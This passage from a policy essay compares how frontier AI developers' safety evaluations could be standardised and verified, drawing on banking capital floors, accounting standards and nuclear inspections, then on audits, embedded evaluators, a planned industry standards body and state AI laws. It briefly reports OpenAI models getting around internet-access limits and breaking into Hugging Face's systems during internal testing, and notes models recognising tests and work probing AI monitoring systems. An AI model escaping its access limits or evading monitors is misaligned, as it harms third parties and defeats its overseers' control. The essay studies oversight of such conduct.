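If the €40 billion comes from a lenient model, the floor corrects most of the error, but if the bank's loans are that safe, it has to hold €3.25 billion more capital than its risk justifies. The bank could also swap some of those loans for riskier ones with the same standard weight, and its requirement would not change until its own model's result passed €72.5 billion. The floor makes it harder for a bank to understate its risk but hides some real differences between banks. To offset that, banks must also publish their figures under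 the standard method, as the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) announced.

A floor works only if banks don't supply the numbers used to calculate it. The complex credit products in the 2013 exercise had a kind of floor, but banks calculated it from their own estimates of default and loss, so the basis of the floor varied more from bank to bank than any of the modelled figures. Anterola and colleagues' formula for the harm that AI adds would have the same weakness if each developer chose its own multiplier for restricted access.

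Agreement on the floor has been hard to maintain. The 2017 timetable set it at 50% from January 2022, rising to 72.5% in January 2027. In the European Union, most of Basel III took effect only in January 2025, with transitional exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Finansregulatorisk*. The European Commission then promised, in *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness*, to assess the floor's impact and examine the exceptions for mortgages and for loans to companies without a credit rating.

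Supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted the French push for relief (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) finds that, of the options, making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements most by 2033, while changes to the rules for trading would help some banks and hurt others. The Commission plans to present a wider banking package in the first quarter of 2027 (ECO, *Bruxelas prepara "pacote legislativo abrangente" para reforçar banca europeia*, 2026).

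American regulators have instead required the largest banks to calculate their capital ratios twice, once by the standard method and once with their own models, and to satisfy the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. In 2026 the agencies proposed to replace the two calculations with a single set of requirements. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* reports that the proposal would end the use of models for credit and operational risk but set no output floor for market-risk models. The proposals would cut the highest-quality capital that the largest banks must hold by an estimated 4.8%, so a more uniform measure isn't necessarily stricter.

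### Companies that adopted accounting standards in name

Accounting standards are closer to a common reporting format for AI. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) set out what a company must state in its accounts and how it must calculate the figures. Some companies adopted the standards or their predecessors voluntarily, and the European Union made IFRS compulsory for the group accounts of listed companies from 2005. Companies as different as airlines and drug makers then had to produce the same kinds of statement.

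In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) studied whether switching to international accounting standards had the effects that supporters expected. If accounts become more informative, investors should find it cheaper to trade a company's shares and should accept a lower return for holding them. The researchers examined companies in many countries, first those that had switched voluntarily and then those that had to. They measured how easily investors could trade the shares and estimated the cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand.

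The researchers divided the companies into "serious" adopters and "label" adopters, which had changed little beyond the name of the standards they used. They looked at changes in three things around the time of the switch: the company's incentives to be open, inferred from features such as its size, ownership and foreign sales; the gap between its reported profits and its cash flows; and the number of financial analysts who followed it. Companies with larger changes towards transparency counted as serious.

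Serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw no such benefit. Averaged across both groups, voluntary adoption often made no difference to trading or the cost of capital. Companies that had to switch showed a similar pattern. Even among serious adopters, the standards may not have caused the improvement, because those companies were changing other things at the same time. Daske and colleagues warn against attributing all of the improvement to the standards.

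Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, found that shares became easier to trade mainly in five EU countries that had substantially changed how they enforced reporting rules at about the time they adopted IFRS. Countries that adopted the standards without such a change showed little benefit, even if their legal systems were already strong. Shares in companies that faced the new enforcement but didn't switch standards at that time also became easier to trade, by a similar amount.

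This is strong evidence that a format achieves little by itself, but not that it is useless, since easier trading is only one possible benefit and enforcers need some standard to enforce. A common format is probably more likely to mislead readers in AI, because investors have money at stake and seem not to have been fooled by the label, whereas many readers of a model report would be. Like the researchers, a monitor could check what else changed when a developer adopted a common format, such as whether it ran more tests or gave evaluators more time.

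### Nuclear inspections planned for each country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. The IAEA uses an agreed unit, the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for a country to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms in every country.

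For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency followed uniform criteria for what to check at each type of site and how often. They aimed to detect missing plutonium within about a month if it was ready for use in a weapon, and within about three months if it was still inside spent reactor fuel. Similar reactors got similar inspections whatever country they were in, and the Agency could report how often it had met its goals. But inspectors spent much of their time in countries with large civil programmes, and concentrated on material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while its declared sites passed routine inspections.

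In response, the Agency obtained wider powers in countries that accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. It also began to plan inspections for each country as a whole. Its staff identify the technically plausible ways the country could get material for a weapon, including secret ones, and estimate how long each would take. They then choose inspections that should detect such activity in time.

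Suppose two countries have identical reactors and store the same amount of spent fuel, but only one has a laboratory that has extracted plutonium. Inspectors following the uniform criteria would treat the reactors alike. If they had a separate plan for each country, they might visit the country with the laboratory more often or at shorter notice, because it could use diverted fuel sooner.

Russia and some other countries objected strongly to the new method in the early 2010s. They argued that it gave the Agency's staff too much discretion, and that countries with the same legal obligations should get the same treatment. They also feared that staff would rely on intelligence from hostile governments, and that a country's political relations would therefore affect how often inspectors came.

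In reports to its board in 2013 and 2014, the Agency replied that it applied the same objectives and procedure to every country with the same type of agreement, and that only the resulting plans differed. The method gave it no new legal powers. The Agency listed the factors that could change a plan, such as the country's nuclear industry, the competence of the country's nuclear authority and the Agency's past experience there, and said it would assess them objectively.

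This is a good answer to the charge that unequal inspections are unfair in themselves, since identical inspections would not give an equal chance of detecting a violation in each country. It answers concerns about discretion less convincingly. Anyone can confirm that a country has a reprocessing plant, but the Agency has to judge how well the country cooperates, which is another listed factor. The Agency keeps the plans confidential, so other countries can't easily check whether it has judged consistently. In a 2018 review, the Agency recognised that it needed to be more consistent, and it has since tried to standardise how staff write the plans.

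### What AI monitors can borrow

The usefulness of the common measures depended heavily on the powers of the regulators and inspectors who used them. Frontier developers resemble one another in some ways, but nobody has comparable powers over them.

| Monitored parties | How similar they are | Power to inspect | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Similar kinds of asset in different proportions | Supervisors can demand data, visit and refuse to approve a model | Higher capital requirements, restrictions and fines |
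| Listed companies | Very different businesses, similar statements | Auditors and national regulators, some much stricter than others | Corrections, fines and lawsuits, depending on the country |
| Countries under nuclear safeguards | From almost no nuclear industry to the complete fuel cycle | International inspectors, within the agreements each country has accepted | Referral to the UN Security Council, where politics affects the outcome |
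| Signatories of the White House accord | Similar core models, different harnesses and releases | External auditors whom each company hires | Mainly damage to reputation |

The banks' exercise is the easiest to copy. The signatories could each run their own tests on the same model, whereas most proposals for comparing AI developers involve running one test on many models. A model with open weights would be suitable, because every developer could download the same copy. If six developers tested it for help with cyberattacks and reached very different conclusions, the differences would have to come from their methods or from chance. The size of those differences would give a rough estimate of the protocol error, which partly determines the value of a common protocol. However, developers' tools might not suit a model they hadn't built, and developers might test more carefully than usual if they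 knew others would see their results.

The 72.5% floor is harder to transfer to AI, because it relies on a unit that can be multiplied. A regulator can calculate 72.5% of €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, but a model that scores 58% on a test isn't 72.5% as dangerous as one that scores 80%. The American rule that the stricter of two results applies needs no unit of risk. An evaluator could set separate thresholds for the common test and the developer's own test, and require safeguards if the model reached either. Somebody would still have to justify both thresholds, and two tests will produce more false alarms than one.

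Bank supervisors also had a reason to preserve some differences between banks' risk models. The Basel Committee warned that if all banks measured risk in the same way, they might all react to a shock in the same way, which could make the financial system less stable. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their own tests alongside a common one, although the risk is that they would all share the common test's errors, not that they would cause a market crash.

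AI monitors could borrow the idea of a common procedure that produces different inspections from nuclear safeguards. The inspections could depend, for instance, on how each developer releases its models. To answer complaints of favouritism, the monitor would need to publish the factors it considers and apply them to every signatory. The comparison has limits, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure plutonium in kilograms and knows a great deal about the routes to a bomb. AI evaluators have no comparable list of routes to every kind of catastrophe, and a new model may open a route that nobody had considered.

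The slow pace of standard-setting in banking would be a serious problem for AI. Regulators agreed on the output floor about nine years before the date set for its full level, and European regulators are still arguing over it. By contrast, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose about eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both tested in 2026. Signatories would do better to make a long-term agreement on who chooses the tests, how to combine the results and what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold, and to let the evaluator change the tests and numerical thresholds with each generation of models.

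## Who can verify what a common report says?

An evaluator that changes its tests with each generation of models still has to establish that the published results are true. Suppose two developers fill in the same form for a common test of hacking ability, on which a score of 50% triggers safeguards, and both report 40%. The first tested a version of its model from three weeks before release, and later training raised the score to 55%. The second tested the released version in two harnesses, got 40% in one and 60% in the other, and left out the 60%. Both models need safeguards, but a reader comparing the forms would conclude that neither does.

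### What a checker needs to see

To catch the first developer, a checker has to know which version of the model was tested and whether that version is the one now on sale. The form may give a version number, but that number comes from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors develop a statistical signature for each model, which could be a pattern in how it answers a set of prompts, and compare the signatures of the tested and released models. A match rules out a swapped model, though the developer may still have given the released model new tools or weaker filters.

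Logs are the full record of what the model received and did during the test. With them, the checker can see which safeguards were on and recount the score to rule out mistakes in grading and arithmetic, but cannot rule out that the developer left a run out of the logs. If the checker can also rerun the test on the same model with the same settings, that will expose a score that was invented or due largely to chance. It will not expose a fault in the test itself, because the same fault will affect the new result.

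None of this would catch the second developer, because its 40% is genuine. The checker has to find out about a test that nobody reported. It could interview staff, or compare the developer's records of computing use with the tests it declared. If the records show 900 hours of testing and the declared tests account for only 600, the developer has to explain the other 300. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult, and expect less thorough audits to rely on what the company says about its computing use. A short test might also use too little computing power to stand out in the records.

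### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, which they describe as measuring or analysing what a system or company is like. An outsider that independently runs the hacking test is evaluating the model, while one that checks whether the developer's 40% came from the run it described is verifying a claim. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, includes both and relies on deep access to non-public information.

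One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level gives auditors all the access they would have at the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still can't rule out | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
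| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, relevant internal communications, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

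The level of audit assurance a monitor needs depends on the promise. To check that a company has hired an auditor, a monitor needs little more than the contract. For a threshold promise, AAL-2 seems to be the minimum, because it is the lowest level at which auditors would expect to notice cherry-picked results. They would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests. A mutual slowdown needs at least AAL-3, at which auditors could confirm that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed size. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and a rival that has to stop its own training based on the audit is likely to be sceptical.

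In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If developers follow that advice, audits could corroborate the common reports on thresholds but could not support a mutual pause. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are guesses, and many of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

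A narrower scheme describes what an evaluator gets for a single test of dangerous capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model.
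- AL2 is grey-box access, which adds limited internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access, in which evaluators can examine the model's internal activity and retrain it, with comprehensive information.

Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous capability when they have more access and more time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research (2026) argues that white-box access has become necessary because models can recognise tests.

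Deep access can also expose a developer's secrets. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size. Evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that arrangements have to protect both sides. Secure hardware can in principle run a private test on a private model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

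### What a common protocol saves, and what a checklist misses

A common protocol makes audits cheaper because the auditor learns it only once. Suppose that writing and checking the software for one test costs $200,000 and each run costs $100,000. Auditing six developers would cost $1.8 million if each had its own test and $800,000 if they shared one. The saving would be smaller if the auditor had to adapt the test to each system. Standard contracts would also help, since evaluators and developers mostly negotiate each contract separately and in confidence.

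Auditors may check only what is on the common list. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor could tick every item for a company's main chatbot and miss a riskier model, with wider permissions, that the company uses internally for other work. In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during internal testing, which a checklist for released products would not have covered.

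Open-ended testing can find problems that a list leaves out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which nobody could have put on a form in advance.

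Brundage and colleagues propose standardising the steps of an audit and the criteria for sufficient evidence, but letting auditors choose their methods and widen the scope as they go. That seems right, although a company paying by the hour has an incentive to hold the auditor to the standard steps. A contract could address this by reserving a fixed share of the hours, perhaps a third, for whatever the auditor thinks worth examining.

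### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went well beyond a checklist in September 2026, when it pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Six days after Anthropic's pledge, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such arrangements need. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people whose organisations do this work.

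They set five conditions. Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise. The evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for narrow reasons such as security and customers' privacy. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

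By the end of November, both companies had made agreements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Agreed work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrower reviews, which Anthropic must approve before publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
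| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR's team got company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access excludes customers' data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent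 evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the consultancy Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators and narrower terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

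OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it may well satisfy them, but argues that it doesn't satisfy Altman's much stronger pledge of employee-like access. The accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how much that person may see, so a company can comply while giving less access than Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, however, lists a good deal that OpenAI will share where an assessment needs it, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators without committing their companies to anything specific.

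### When access produces little evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that such access leads to useful results. Access alone does not guarantee them. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues report, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

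Even when an evaluator has good access, outsiders may be able to inspect little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, uses extensive access to Anthropic's internal data to examine how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

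On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A comparison of public reports could not have produced that judgement, which matters more than the agreement on low risk if a commitment attaches duties to a threshold.

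Access also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to be sure results are very informative outside the test's settings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A common protocol can help make tests repeatable.

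### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, tries to count how often developers respond to the problems evaluators find. Its four researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

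The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

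The true rate of response could be anywhere from 14% upwards, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues also cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed before release. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of what is significant and what is proportionate. One of them, Stephen Casper, has co-written several of the proposals for deeper access that this section describes, so he is hardly neutral on whether the present system works.

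The result is still useful, because a monitor faces the same lack of information from developers as the researchers did. A common reporting format could reduce this gap with just one line for each significant outside finding, stating what the developer did about it and when, or why it did nothing. An evaluator could then check the fix. Charnock, Williams and colleagues similarly recommend that, for embedded assessments, the developer publish a plan for adopting the evaluator's recommendations and report on its progress.

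### Who pays, and how few can do the work

*FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluators on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted by the developer) to third-party (independent). By that definition, the auditors that companies hire under the accord are second-party. As a result, frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

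Paying evaluators the same whatever they find is an obvious safeguard, but an evaluator may still be lenient to win its next contract. Accounting rules limit this temptation by treating a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Those limits don't suit a market this small. An evaluator that worked only for the accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, and call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

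Finding independent auditors is also a problem, because many experts in frontier AI hold shares in the companies and excluding them all could leave too few. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company under audit, and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks closer to consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it finds. The boundary would also matter for Accenture if it did other business with Anthropic.

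METR appears twice in the table of agreements because few organisations have the necessary expertise. Using the same evaluator at several companies makes their results easier to compare, but if that evaluator overlooks a type of problem, it will overlook it at every company. This is another kind of shared error, and a common protocol does not correct it. A second evaluator with a different background might, which is a good reason for companies to admit several evaluators, as the open letter demands.

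### Comparing findings across companies

METR's two sets of terms also show how hard it is to compare evaluators' findings across companies. Suppose two developers each have a 30% chance of a serious fault in their internal safeguards. An evaluator with employee-like access to the first developer would find such a fault 80% of the time, and one with narrow access to the second would find it 20% of the time. If both evaluators publish the same statement, that they found no serious fault, the chance that one exists falls to 8% for the first developer but only to 26% for the second.

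Ranking developers by the number of faults evaluators find would be even more misleading. The developer that gave evaluators more access would be four times as likely to have a fault exposed, so it would rank lower for being open and have a reason to offer less access next time.

Confidentiality also makes companies harder to compare. METR may know enough to say which company monitors its agents better, but a comparison would have to comply with its contracts with both companies. Anthropic may redact the details that explain the difference to avoid helping its rivals. Evaluators from different organisations can't normally show each other their evidence at all.

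Embedded evaluators could publish comparable findings without identical contracts if the companies agreed on a short list of questions that every evaluator answers in public, such as whether the released model was the one tested, whether the company declared all its tests, and whether it acted on earlier findings. Each answer would be "yes", "no" or "could not establish", and would state what access it was based on and any request the company refused. Such brief answers would seldom reveal a trade secret. Evaluators could use whatever methods suited the company, and a developer that granted too little access would get several answers of "could not establish" instead of a clean report.

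## Who writes the standards, and may competitors monitor each other?

Somebody has to write those common questions and decide which tests every developer takes. Three of the companies that would face the tests are planning an organisation to do this. Governments have written their own reporting rules. American competition law limits what rivals may agree on and tell each other.

### The planned Standards Authority

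In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test frontier models before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

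Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers at their expense. Although FINRA is private, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the only first-hand confirmation, and it covers little beyond the fact of the collaboration. The other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to a news outlet. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the first talks to before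 Dario Amodei's September call for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator's claim of an October launch remains unconfirmed.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but the government dropped out of the plan because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set out how developers should test models before release and report safety incidents, and what outside auditors must do to become certified.

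*গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo's account of the same reporting, adds that the Authority would turn the three companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. For instance, an untestable promise of "adequate" safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks might become a requirement that five skilled attackers, given 40 hours each, fail to get past them. Of the Authority's functions, this one bears most directly on joint commitments.

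In September, the companies had still not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or only write standards for others to use. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it. The reports name no members beyond the three founders, so it is unclear whether Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which also signed the White House accord, would join.

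| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July) | Reported plan (September) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government role | A federal agency supervises it | Washington backs it | None |
| Who takes part | Brokers who deal with the public must join | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer in the US market | Three founders, others undecided |
| Own inspections or tests | Inspects its members | Tests models | Undecided |
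| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

A broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business, but a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. As reported, the plan could produce good tests and clear definitions of a breach, but it has no obvious way to make a company take the tests.

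### What the law makes developers report

Some public rules already have that power, although they set few technical requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code that summer, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

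Under that chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report when it releases a model. In the report, the developer has to justify the decision to release, describe the evaluations and safeguards, and include any available reports from outside evaluators, as well as at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets less than this. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 included a sample question. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

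California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

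New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely. The Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Can a monitor compare developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | A full report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | The AI Office can compare methods and reasoning, but developers choose their own tests |
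| California, SB 53 | A framework; a summary of risk assessments with each new model; regular summaries of risks from models used internally; critical incidents within 15 days | The public, except that incidents and internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Only on whether each document exists and covers the required subjects |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar model reports; critical incidents within 72 hours | The public, with incidents going to the state | As in California |

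None of these rules prescribes a common test. One developer could report that experts found its model gave no significant help with biological weapons, while another could report a score of 44% on a virology test, with a margin of error. Both could satisfy SB 53, but a reader could not rank them. The law is more useful for checking one developer at a time, because it makes a voluntary framework enforceable in court. However, Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks are so vague that a court would struggle to identify a breach.

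Incident reports should be easier to compare, since each law applies one definition to every developer. But a company with better monitoring will discover more incidents and look worse. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents in anonymous and aggregated form, so the public will learn roughly how many there were but not which companies had them.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which addresses a weakness of the other laws, which mostly rely on developers' own reports without checking them. As the previous section explained, audits would allow comparisons only if the auditors applied the same criteria and had similar access. If states accepted auditors certified by the Standards Authority, the audited companies would have helped decide who was qualified to audit them, even though a public law required the audits.

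The law can also refer to private standards more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Authority published a testing protocol that the industry accepted, these developers would have to explain publicly how they had taken it into account, though they could still decide not to use it.

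### Should industry write the standards?

The companies know more than anyone about how their systems work and fail, and they can change a test as soon as it stops working. In the proposal quoted by The Straits Times, Hassabis argued that industry should provide most of the money because the body will need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The government may not be able to supply either. According to Prothom Alo, people involved in the plan doubt that the federal centre for AI standards has the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. These people have an interest in saying so, but public bodies have had trouble competing for the same specialists.

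In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers its specialists' expertise to an industry-wide effort instead of mandating requirements. It hopes the resulting best practice will later inform formal technical standards.

The obvious danger is that established companies will write rules that keep others out. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint is about who gets to write common rules, not about having them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere has joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards.

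A rule can shut out competitors without naming them. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.01% of revenue for a company that makes $50 billion, but 10% for one that makes $50 million. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups helps, but it ends when a start-up's model reaches the frontier, just when the company becomes a serious rival. Standards can also favour one technical design. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release would suit companies that keep their models on their own servers, but developers who publish weights could not meet it.

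A well-documented case of this kind comes from American building standards. In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, for its model electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* that Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, had no immunity from competition law. The steel makers had real expertise in conduit and claimed that plastic was a fire hazard, so an outsider at the meeting would have found it hard to tell whether a safety argument was sincere or commercially motivated.

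So the companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to give them the deciding vote. They can propose tests and explain why a harness suits their model badly, while people with no stake in the result decide which tests count. Hassabis's majority-independent board would achieve some of this if the companies didn't choose the independent members. Outside evaluators and government institutes also have expertise, and they did much of the best testing described above.

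### The cases for government and for competition between standards

A government can bind companies that would never volunteer and can stop a release. In June 2026 Amodei argued for a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of India's software industry association, makes a similar comparison in Press Trust of India's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He argues that strong, technically competent regulators made medicines and aircraft safer and won the public's trust without stopping innovation.

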